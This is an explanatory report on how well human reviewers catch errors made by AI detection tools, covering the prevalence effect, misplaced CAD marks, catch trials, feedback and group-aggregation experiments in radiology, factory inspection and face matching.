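In "plausible" misses, the person without a patch was relatively hard to see, for example because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In "implausible" misses, the person was in plain sight. In a false alarm, the AI marked an object such as a safety vest or a poster as a person. The table gives the average ratings.

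| What the AI did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked everyone correctly | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Plausible miss | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Implausible miss | 53.9 | – | – |
| False alarm | – | 78.8 | – |
| Plausible miss and false alarm | – | – | 65.1 |

In the first experiment, the AI's ratings fell by about 29 points when it missed a person who was hard to see, and by only 12 more when the person was obvious. Participants weren't very forgiving even when the missed people were barely visible, rating the AI around 70. A false alarm by itself lowered ratings by about 16 points in the second experiment, but adding one to a miss lowered them by only 6 in the third.

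The missed person's position made the biggest difference to ratings. Among the plausible misses in the first experiment, the average rating was 36.3 when the person was on the tracks right in front of the train and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks. The other two experiments found similar gaps. Participants seem to have rated the AI on avoiding collisions, even though an instruction video had told them explicitly that it could not judge danger and that its only task was to detect people.

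This is understandable, since nobody wants a train that fails to detect people on the tracks. But it is a problem when auditing the detector, because two detectors with identical error rates could get very different scores depending on where people were standing. Danger may also explain some of the other differences. People who were hard to see were often further away, which gave the train more time to brake. Misses scored worse than false alarms off the tracks only when the missed person or falsely marked object was close to the train.

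People may not recognize some AI errors as errors. Several participants wrote that the AI ought to mark a dangerous object, such as a pram on the tracks, even though its job was to mark people. An auditor who thinks that way may not count a false alarm on a pram as a mistake. In the first experiment, participants also praised the AI for marking people who were only tiny dots in the distance. Those marks were correct, because there were no false alarms in that experiment, but the participants couldn't see that the dots were people. They might also have praised the AI for wrongly marking an equally tiny object.

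Participants rated errors they were shown, so the ratings don't measure whether people would detect such errors at work. Participants first saw each sequence without patches, and then the original and marked images side by side. They could go back to earlier images, and two thirds of the sequences contained an error. A train operator's staff would have none of these advantages when monitoring a live feed, where errors are rare. Missing a person lying half hidden on the tracks received one of the lowest ratings, but this error may well be among the hardest for staff to notice.

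Müller's participants were also lay people. Müller suggests that railway experts might have put even more weight on danger, and AI experts might have paid more attention to what the system could do.

### An AI false alarm leaves something to inspect

In Müller's images, a false alarm is a red patch on a signpost or a vest, and a miss is a person with no patch. Comparing the marked image with the unmarked one is easy when they are side by side and show only a few people, but in most jobs the comparison isn't that easy.

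If a head-CT tool marks a speck of calcium as blood, the radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether the tool is right, however many images the scan has. If the tool misses a bleed, no mark shows her where to look, so she can find it only by searching the whole scan as she would without the tool. Suppose a scan has 40 images, the tool marks two of them, and she spends three seconds on each image. She can check the marked images in six seconds, but checking the rest for anything the tool missed takes almost two minutes more, and on most scans she will find nothing.

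Even with simple shapes, people find it harder to notice that something is missing than that something is there. They quickly spot a circle with a line through it among plain circles, but they have to search item by item to find a plain circle among circles with lines. Psychologists call this a search asymmetry. A person the AI failed to mark in a crowd of marked people is a bit like the plain circle, though Müller didn't measure how long participants took to find such a person.

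Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied both wrong and missing suggestions in realistic work. The suggestions came from text-matching methods that predate today's language models. The 18 participants read hospital notes, picked out every medical concept and matched each one to a standard label from a list of more than 400,000. Levy and colleagues describe the participants as clinicians and domain experts, although 14 were still at medical school.

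In the first stage, participants highlighted the terms themselves. Two of the three groups then got ten suggested labels for each term and could search the full list if none fitted. For one of these two groups, the researchers had removed the correct label from some sets of suggestions.

Participants in that group were good at noticing when the software couldn't handle a term, and searched further 82% of the time. When the researchers had deleted a label that the software would normally have offered, participants searched further only 73% of the time. They labelled 53% of those terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other two groups, one of which had no suggestions at all. They apparently assumed that the software would have shown a suitable label if one existed. Some recorded that there was none, and others chose a similar but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" instead of "echocardiogram"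 for "echo".

The skipped searches could account for nearly the whole drop. If those who searched had done as well as the group without suggestions and everyone else had failed, the result would have been about 55%. The participants had a sensible idea of what the software did well, but it misled them on the terms where the software failed unexpectedly.

In the second stage, the software highlighted about three quarters of the concepts in advance and chose a label for each. Participants could accept, change or delete these suggestions and were supposed to add whatever was missing.

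| Problem with the suggestions | What was on the screen | How often participants fixed or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on the right words | A label to check | 83% |
| Highlight on words that needed none | A highlight to check | 67% |
| No highlight where one was needed | Nothing | 58% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the terms without a highlight tended to be harder. People who worked without any suggestions found only 74% of them, so the drop from 74% to 58% among people with suggestions is a better measure of the suggestions' effect. Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, but comparing participants with their own first-stage results shows the same pattern. People who now had highlights found 12% fewer of these harder terms on average, and people without highlights found 4% more.

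Participants didn't notice the change in themselves. In the exit survey, everyone who had received highlights said they made the remaining terms easier to find. One participant wrote that they "made sure to double check" for missing annotations, but their success rate on the harder terms had fallen from 63% to 37%. An employer who asked reviewers whether they still looked for what the AI had left out would probably get an honest but wrong answer. Participants' skill in the first stage didn't predict how much their performance fell.

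Levy and colleagues suggest that one person could annotate the notes without highlights, and a second could then add any terms that only the software had found. The first person would still search the notes in full, but the process would take more work.

People don't always check information properly, even when it is on the screen. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested the label "persistence", which the medical vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. The word looked right, and ten participants accepted it, even though the label's category was displayed and its definition was one click away.

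Skitka's flight simulation found the opposite pattern. Participants followed wrong instructions more often than they overlooked unannounced events. Two features of the task may explain the difference. The unannounced events appeared on gauges that participants were supposed to watch anyway, so they could still see an event that the aid missed. The wrong instructions also told participants what to do, whereas a highlight on a scan only shows a radiologist where to look.

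## How the rarity of errors affects detection

If an AI gets 98% of its outputs right, its reviewer has to find one wrong output in every fifty. This rarity makes errors harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. But rarity can also help a reviewer, depending on what is rare. For example, people immediately find a single blue letter on a card of green and brown ones.

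### Four things that can be rare

A radiologist checking a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans could meet all four.

| What is rare | Example | Does it draw attention? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI error, across many cases | The tool gets 1 scan in 50 wrong | No |
| An odd item within one display | One result is red in a list of black ones | Yes, it pops out |
| A recommendation the AI seldom gives | The tool reports a bleed on 1 scan in 17 | Only if she knows how seldom it does so |
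| An unusual input | The patient is a baby, and the tool learned from adults | Only if she knows what is usual for the tool |

The red result stands out because everything it differs from is on the screen at the same time. An error that occurs once in fifty scans is harder to spot because the 49 correct results aren't there for comparison. An unusual input, such as a scan of a baby, may be a good reason for suspicion, since AI systems often do worse on inputs unlike their training data. But the radiologist still doesn't know where on the scan to look.

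An AI tool may rarely make a particular recommendation but often be wrong when it does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed. The tool reports 90 of these, and also wrongly reports a bleed on 5% of the other 9,900 scans. In total, it reports 585 bleeds, about 1 scan in 17, and 85% of those reports are wrong. It clears the other 9,415 scans, of which 10 show a bleed, or about 1 in 940. A radiologist who checks every reported bleed will soon come to expect mistakes, but she could check cleared scans for weeks without finding one. The research on rare targets therefore applies mainly to her checks of cleared scans.

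### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search crowded pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in the share of missed targets the prevalence effect.

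*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the usual two-part explanation for why people more often miss rare targets. When targets are rare, a searcher demands more evidence before deciding that an item is a target, and she gives up the search sooner. Either change could make a radiologist miss a bleed.

A change of criterion can explain the extra misses in Fleck and Mitroff's own results. They asked people to find a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among toys, clothes and other objects. One group of ten missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures had one and 31% when only 2% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 0.7% to 0.06%. Putting these averages into the signal detection formulas gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.7 in both cases, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. If misses and false alarms are each as serious as before, the best c for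 someone with that sensitivity would rise by about 1.0. By that standard, the group's adjustment was reasonable, if anything slightly too small.

Most other experiments have had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1–30% of displays had a target with one in which 40–60% did. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not differ significantly. This shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger. Novices and professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably.

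The figure of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data that Caruso and colleagues needed. But only a large number of missing results would make an effect of this size disappear.

The evidence that people give up sooner when targets are rare is more mixed. Chen and Howe's participants took 13.5 seconds on average to decide that a display had no letter T when Ts were rare, and 22.8 seconds when they were common. But in a second experiment, which used blurry discs, the times were almost the same, at 15.2 and 14.9 seconds. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the reason people miss rare targets more often in searches where the items move.

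When errors are rare, a reviewer can also skip checking entirely. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers of financial summaries made fewer checks when the experimenter truthfully told them that errors were rarer. At an error rate of 2%, about three in four checked nothing. We can't infer from this how often people would do the same, but a person with a long queue and a reliable AI has a similar incentive to skip checks.

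A more accurate AI can leave fewer errors undetected even though the prevalence effect makes reviewers more likely to miss each one. A group of participants in Fleck and Mitroff's study missed 19% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of searches and 31% when they appeared in 2%. If reviewers missed AI errors at those rates, an AI with 100 errors in 1,000 outputs would leave 19 undetected, and one with 20 errors would leave about 6.

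### Missed cancers and missed weapons

Volunteers searching for toy-sized hammers have little at stake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect also occurs among radiologists doing their real job. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialists at a large teaching hospital. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months after this part ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

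| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Evidently the cancers were visible, and something about the clinic made the radiologists less likely to report them.

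Rarity is the obvious explanation, but the two settings differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder with patients they believe to be real. That's fair, but a false alarm in the clinic would send a healthy woman for more tests, whereas one in the laboratory would have no consequences. That alone would be a reason to report more cancers in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues couldn't vary rarity within a single setting, because filling a real clinic's list with cancers would have revealed the experiment, and a laboratory version with cancer in 1% of scans would have required thousands of normal scans.

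The formulas give a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were stricter in the clinic. Their d′ also looks lower there, at 1.4 against 1.8, although with only 100 cases this could easily be chance. If the consequences of each kind of error had been the same in both settings, the best c would have risen by nearly 3 as the prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. The radiologists did adjust to rarity, but their c rose by only about 0.4.

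An earlier study, published by David Gur and colleagues in 2003, appeared to contradict this by finding that prevalence didn't affect how accurately radiologists detected disease in a laboratory. However, their measure of accuracy doesn't depend on the criterion. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if the criterion had changed.

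Very rare targets are difficult to study in a laboratory, because an experimenter would need thousands of displays to show each one a few times. Researchers have instead used data from the smartphone game Airport Scanner, in which players look for banned items in X-rays of luggage. Thirty of the game's 78 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs report that detection followed a logarithmic curve, which means that each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

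Players in the game saw plenty of banned items overall, but how well they spotted a particular item depended on how often that item appeared. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms. Around one in 100 shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. The same could be true of AI errors. A radiologist might correct the tool every day but see a report that confuses left and right only once a year. Players may have found ultra-rare items hard to spot partly because they had few chances to learn what they looked like.

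### Rare errors that are easy to see

Anina Rich and colleagues found in 2008 that the prevalence effect occurs even in very simple displays, including ones where the target pops out. People still missed more of the targets when they were rare. Chen and Howe explain that most of these misses happened because people had pressed "absent" many times in a row and pressed it again before they could stop themselves. Making people wait before answering removed the effect in the simple searches, but not in hard ones, where they really had failed to find the target.

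Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff returned to the Airport Scanner data in 2014 to find out why players often found some ultra-rare items but almost never found others. An item's frequency and its salience (how much it stood out) both predicted how often players found it, and frequency was the stronger predictor. Among the ultra-rare items, players found the more salient ones more often. This fits the theory, summarised in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, that people whose criterion has become strict still detect targets that are strikingly visible or typical of their kind.

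Reviewers are therefore more likely to catch a conspicuous error than an inconspicuous one, but they can still miss it. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" two hundred times in a row might click it again just as she notices a blank cell. An atypical error that looks like normal output is the least likely to be caught, because the reviewer would have to search for a long time and be willing to flag an item on weak evidence.

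### Losing concentration

The prevalence effect is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they keep watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the decrement as a problem for pilots and others who monitor automated systems, and cites several studies that found people can't sustain attention effectively for hours.

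In a typical vigilance task, signals appear only briefly, so a person whose mind wanders for a moment can miss one. But in the searches that show the prevalence effect, the display stays on the screen until the person answers. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when people look for two kinds of target in the same session, they miss more of the rarer kind. Tiredness can't explain this difference, because a tired person should do worse on both.

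A radiologist on a night shift can overlook bleeds that the AI tool has missed, both because her concentration fades and because such bleeds are rare. A break might restore her concentration, but it won't make those bleeds more common. Shorter shifts might fix a catch rate that starts high and falls through the night, but probably not one that is low from the first hour.

### When people see more errors than there are

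Rarity can also make people less strict. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to sort dots that ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple. When blue dots became infrequent, people started to call some purple dots blue. Levari's team named this widening of a category as its members become rare "prevalence-induced concept change." It is roughly the opposite of the prevalence effect.

When targets are rare, whether people miss them more often or report more that aren't there seems to depend largely on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had 106 people look for a T among Ls and told them after each answer whether they were right. They missed more Ts, and gave up sooner, when 20% of displays had a T than when 80% did. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. They reported more Ts that weren't there when Ts were rare,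 but rarity had no reliable effect on their misses or search time.

Cox's explanation is that feedback keeps confirming that targets are rare. Without it, someone who has answered "absent" thirty times may wonder whether she is missing something, and start answering "present" on weaker evidence. Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift towards a stricter criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every answer than when they got none.

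The widening effect is much weaker in searches than with Levari's dots. Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) tested people on pictures of skin lesions. When disease was rare, people who got feedback became stricter, while those who didn't became slightly more lenient, though the latter change wasn't statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the usual prevalence effect but didn't reliably reverse it.

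Feedback alone can't explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback, and the participants still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. However, before every 200 pictures, they had read a message saying how common tools would be. The most likely explanation is that people respond to how common they believe targets are, and feedback is one way to form that belief.

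A person reviewing an AI's output rarely gets feedback after each decision. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes this point about security staff who check identity documents. If someone already knew the right answer, nobody would need the human screener. But an AI reviewer can form beliefs about the AI's accuracy in other ways. The supplier may advertise 98% accuracy, and the reviewer gets a little feedback each time she investigates an output and finds that the AI was right. These beliefs probably make her more likely to overlook clear-cut errors, such as a bleed the AI missed.

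Vaguer standards leave more room for reviewers to count milder problems as errors when clear errors become rare. Someone who checks whether an AI's letters to customers are "polite enough" might object to milder and milder phrases as the really rude ones disappear. Her override rate would stay steady while the AI improved, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the AI had not improved.

### Rare mismatches and an automated matcher

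Research on automation suggests that people miss more of a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures of an automated system when its reliability was lower. Even then, they detected fewer problems than people who did the job by hand.

Errors are rare in passport checking, for example, because hardly any travellers carry somebody else's passport. In an earlier experiment without AI, Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found that people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues added an automated matcher to a similar task in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). Their participants, recruited online in London, judged 160 pairs of faces,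 16 of them mismatches. They judged each pair first on their own and then again with the matcher's answer on the screen.

Mueller and colleagues told everyone that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. One group of 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". The system was right on all 160 pairs.

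Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling matches from mismatches when they saw the matcher's answers. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, although copying the matcher would have achieved it. The group that saw only verdicts was more inclined to answer "match", even before seeing the matcher's answer for a pair, and this bias appeared within the first 40 pairs. That group also became overconfident about pairs that were difficult for the matcher, because they couldn't see that its score was close to the threshold.

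Mueller and colleagues conclude that a verdict without a score biases people towards "match" and that border staff should see the score. The recommendation seems sensible, but the experiments don't clearly show that the verdicts caused the bias. In a third experiment, 111 people judged the same faces without a matcher. Their lean towards "match" didn't differ significantly from that of the verdict group, but it was stronger than that of the group shown scores. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that rarity had already produced, while the verdicts left it in place. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 people had rated the similarity of every pair before they started matching.

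A matcher that is almost never wrong also works as feedback. After each pair, its answer showed participants whether they had probably been right, and nine times out of ten that answer was "match". Regular confirmation of this kind strengthens the prevalence effect in other experiments. A radiologist who decides before checking a reliable tool's answer gets the same kind of confirmation from every clear scan.

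Since the matcher made no errors, the experiments can't show how often people would catch one. They also don't show whether people examine a recommendation more carefully when the AI seldom gives it. The matcher labeled only 10% of pairs a "mismatch", but Mueller and colleagues didn't vary that share. Besides being rarer than a "match", a "mismatch" suggests that somebody is committing fraud.

A direct test would have to change only how often a verdict appears. For example, two groups could use matchers whose "mismatch" verdicts are right 80% of the time, with one matcher giving that verdict on 5% of pairs and the other on 50%. If people in the first group spent longer on each "mismatch" and caught a larger share of the wrong ones, rarity itself would be increasing scrutiny. Rarity could also reduce scrutiny, because people may assume that a machine that seldom reports a mismatch is probably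 right when it does.

### Letting people correct themselves

If some misses come from pressing the wrong key, letting people correct their answers should reduce them. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 participants a key that reversed their previous answer. The table shows how many tools each group missed.

| Share of pictures with a tool | No correction key | With the key, before corrections | With the key, after corrections |
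|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who had a correction key missed no more tools at a prevalence of 2% than at 10%. About 94% of their corrections fixed a miss, so they weren't changing answers at random. They had seen the tool and pressed the wrong key. People without a correction key seem to have noticed their mistakes too, since they slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them they were wrong.

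This result also shows a limit of the signal detection formulas. In the formulas, the extra misses appeared as a stricter criterion, but many participants had the evidence they needed and simply answered too fast.

Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. The researchers doubted that hasty answers explain many missed tumours. Chen and Howe's later work supports this doubt. They report that in harder searches, neither a chance to correct the last answer nor a request to confirm it removed the prevalence effect. An undo button is easy to add and would suit jobs where people approve AI outputs every few seconds, such as moderating comments, but it won't help someone who never suspects an error, such as a lawyer who doesn't realise that a citation is fake.

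### Planting errors

Another approach is to add targets on purpose so that they are less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

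Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets, or catch trials, could replace a second reader in breast screening. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this with student volunteers and artificial images, 4% of which had a target. In the alternative, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always had a target, which raised the prevalence of targets to 44%. The readers knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

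With catch trials, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. When the targets were blurry discs meant to resemble tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also compared catch trials only with double reading, not with a single reader working without catch trials. A hospital that has one person checking its AI might still gain from planted errors if it considers a missed bleed much worse than a false alarm.

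In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results. Their 102 participants looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped people find more of the Ts in the 250 ordinary displays, whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Becker and colleagues infer that people became better at finding targets, not just readier to report them.

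That inference is shaky because false alarms were already so rare. If people start out finding 68% of targets with 1% false alarms, and then relax their criterion enough to find 76%, the formulas predict only about 1.8% false alarms. An experiment could easily miss such a small rise. A later experiment that tracked people's eyes provides better evidence. With planted targets, people failed to look at the real target on 12.5% of the displays that had one, down from 17.8%. They looked at the right items sooner, without looking at more items overall.

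People learn to look for the kinds of target that experimenters plant. In one experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Similarly, if a law firm plants fake citations in AI-written briefs, its staff may get good at spotting fake citations but still overlook real rulings that the AI has misread. The firm would need to plant many kinds of error, and it still couldn't plant the kinds nobody has thought of.

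Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they spot one. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could insert known cases in the same way to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. Hospitals could also plant AI errors to measure how many their staff miss, even if this did nothing to improve detection. They would have to remember that this measures how often staff catch planted errors, and that planting them makes errors more common.

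### Changing the feedback

An organisation can also leave the work as it is and change only the examples on which people get feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried this on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for blasts, a kind of cancerous blood cell. A third of the images came with feedback, and the other two thirds were the real work, in which 20% of the cells were blasts. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.

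When blasts were as common in the feedback images as in the real work, people who gave yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When half the feedback images were blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The work was the same in both cases, and only their impression of how common blasts were had changed. As with catch trials, an organisation would want this shift only if misses do it considerably more harm than false alarms.

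Epping and colleagues also looked at whether adding people solves the problem. In earlier data, where 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them, so each person was right about a blast 48.9% of the time. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting helps only when each person is more likely than not to be right, and people can fall below that point when the thing they are looking for is rare. If three people each have a 48.9% chance of spotting a blast and judge independently, their majority vote will spot it 48.4% of the time, slightly less often than one person alone. In the real data, too, larger groups missed more blasts.

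Reviewers catch more errors when any one of them can stop an output. The EU's AI Act will require two people to separately confirm some biometric matches. If each misses half of the wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter will get past both. But their mistakes are probably related, because both know that wrong matches are rare and may struggle with the same faces. According to Becker and colleagues, experiments on pairs of searchers have had conflicting results on whether a second person reduces the prevalence effect.

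The best result in the field experiment came from asking for more than a yes or no. Some participants gave the probability that each cell was a blast, and Epping and colleagues then corrected these numbers with a formula:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. The number a stretches or shrinks the log-odds of people's answers, and b moves them all up or down. Epping and colleagues chose a and b by comparing people's answers on the feedback images with the truth. With a = 1 and b = 1, a 30% chance of a blast becomes 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

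The correction worked on groups but not on individuals. When Epping and colleagues applied it to each person's answers, in the condition with 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed nearly 60% of the blasts. When they then averaged nine people's answers and also corrected the average, the group missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A simple vote among nine people on yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Before they were corrected, the averages were far too low. About three quarters of the images that groups had rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts were in fact blasts.

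The participants were labelling cells from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for people checking an AI. To use the method, a hospital would need several reviewers for each scan, their estimates of the chance that the tool is wrong, and a set of scans with known answers. But it wouldn't have to persuade its radiologists to be more suspicious of the tool, because it could correct their estimates afterwards.

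## Marks, alerts and warnings that direct attention

Telling reviewers that errors are common makes them more willing to report errors but doesn't help them find any. Many AI tools therefore show people where to look. Software that reads mammograms draws a box around a suspicious patch, and some chatbot interfaces highlight words that the model gave a low probability.

A red box on a grey scan draws a radiologist's eyes almost at once. If there is a tumour inside the box, she will probably find it. But the time she spends on the box leaves her less time to search the rest of the scan, and once she has checked it, she may feel that she has finished. If there is no box, she may take that as a sign that the scan is normal. A mark therefore helps when it is on the target, but the tool can do harm when it marks the wrong place or misses the target.

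### A box in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this in a simulated chocolate factory. In each of two experiments, 30 participants had five seconds per picture to decide whether one of the 81 chocolate bars in a mould was damaged. Before each picture, they read the verdict of a simulated AI, "faulty" or "okay". In half of each experiment, a red box also showed where the AI had supposedly found the fault. The verdict or the box was wrong on 30% of trials. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer in the second experiment, where all the faults were hard to see.

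| What the AI did | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and boxed it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Said "faulty" correctly, but boxed an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% (not significant) |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% (not significant) |
| Said "okay" correctly | 2.8% | 2.2% (not significant) |

Overall, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and made people about a third faster. But when the box was in the wrong place, people missed more than half of the faults. Eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the damaged bar on only 54% of the trials with a misplaced box, down from 75%, which could account for most of the extra errors.

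Participants seem to have checked the boxed bar, seen that it was intact, and concluded that the whole mould was fine. This worked well when the AI had reported a fault in an intact mould. They searched for about half as long as they did without a box, and made no more errors than they did without one. But nobody can tell a false alarm from a box on the wrong bar of a faulty mould without searching the other 80 bars.

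When the box was misplaced, the AI was still right that the mould contained a fault. But the misplaced box, which was meant to justify that verdict, led people to reject it. A bad explanation can therefore lead people to override a correct AI.

In this experiment, a correct box lowered the error rate by about 31 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by about 25. If those effects stayed constant, boxes on damaged moulds would do more good than harm as long as at least 45% of them were in the right place. But the effects would probably change with accuracy, because people rely more on marks that are usually right and so do worse when one is wrong, as Müller and colleagues note in their survey of earlier research. The design of the mark has a similar effect. In one radiology experiment, people found more tumours inside a complete circle than inside a dashed one, but missed more outside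 the complete circle.

### When to show the marks

Two thirds of the chocolate moulds had a fault, but Kunar (2022) studied marks on much rarer targets in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on medical images. In each of two experiments, 20 students learned to recognise tumours and then read 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions. Kunar had added a tumour to 100 of the 1,000 images. Of these, 60 had a red box around the tumour, 20 had one around healthy tissue, and 20 had no box. Another 225 boxes appeared on healthy mammograms.

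| When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: with the mammogram | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: on request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: with the mammogram | 29% | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

When participants could choose, they looked at the boxes on only 34% of trials, so they missed many correct boxes but also avoided many false ones. They weren't significantly more likely to look when there was a cancer, so they weren't saving the software for the cases where they needed it.

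Kunar recommends showing the boxes every time, after the reader has searched alone and given an answer. The US Food and Drug Administration also requires this order. Participants missed fewer cancers this way, but they may not have seen more of them in the images. Their second look lasted only about half a second, so they are unlikely to have searched the image again. Kunar suggests that when a box appeared, they assumed the software had detected something they had overlooked, and changed their answer to "cancer".

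Participants never had to say where the cancer was, so someone who answered "cancer" because of a box around healthy tissue got credit for finding a tumour elsewhere in the image. The drop in misses with later boxes came from such images, and overall sensitivity (d′) was no higher than when the boxes appeared at once. In a clinic, a false mark might still help a patient if it led to further tests, but a radiologist who examined only the marked spot could send her home with the tumour undetected.

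However, participants missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers when the boxes appeared later, compared with 6% when they appeared with the image, perhaps because some stuck to their first answer. Expecting a mark may also weaken the first search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew marks would follow searched less of the image than people working without the software.

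In both experiments, people missed far more cancers that had no box than cancers with a correct one. Kunar calls this over-reliance, but some of it is sensible, because cancers were much rarer on unmarked images. Of the 305 mammograms with a box, 80 (26%) contained a cancer, compared with 20 (3%) of the 695 without one. Still, in earlier experiments by Kunar's team, people using software were much more likely to miss a tumour it had left unmarked than people who had no software.

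The participants were students, and their data from the first experiment were poor. Kunar excluded 14% of the trials, apparently mostly because people had answered in under a fifth of a second. Experienced radiologists might respond to marks differently. Müller and colleagues cite a mammography study in which marks helped the weaker readers but made the best ones worse. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a large comparison of American screening centres in which radiologists did no better with CAD than without it, though the software was older. It also cites more recent research in which AI, as a supporting reader, did as well as a second human reader or sometimes better.

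### What the message says

A box might mislead people just because it is hard to ignore. If so, a written message beside the image should do less harm, since it doesn't draw the eye to any part of the scan. Patterson and Kunar tested four kinds of message on 152 students, with a separate group for each. Every student saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The computer flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

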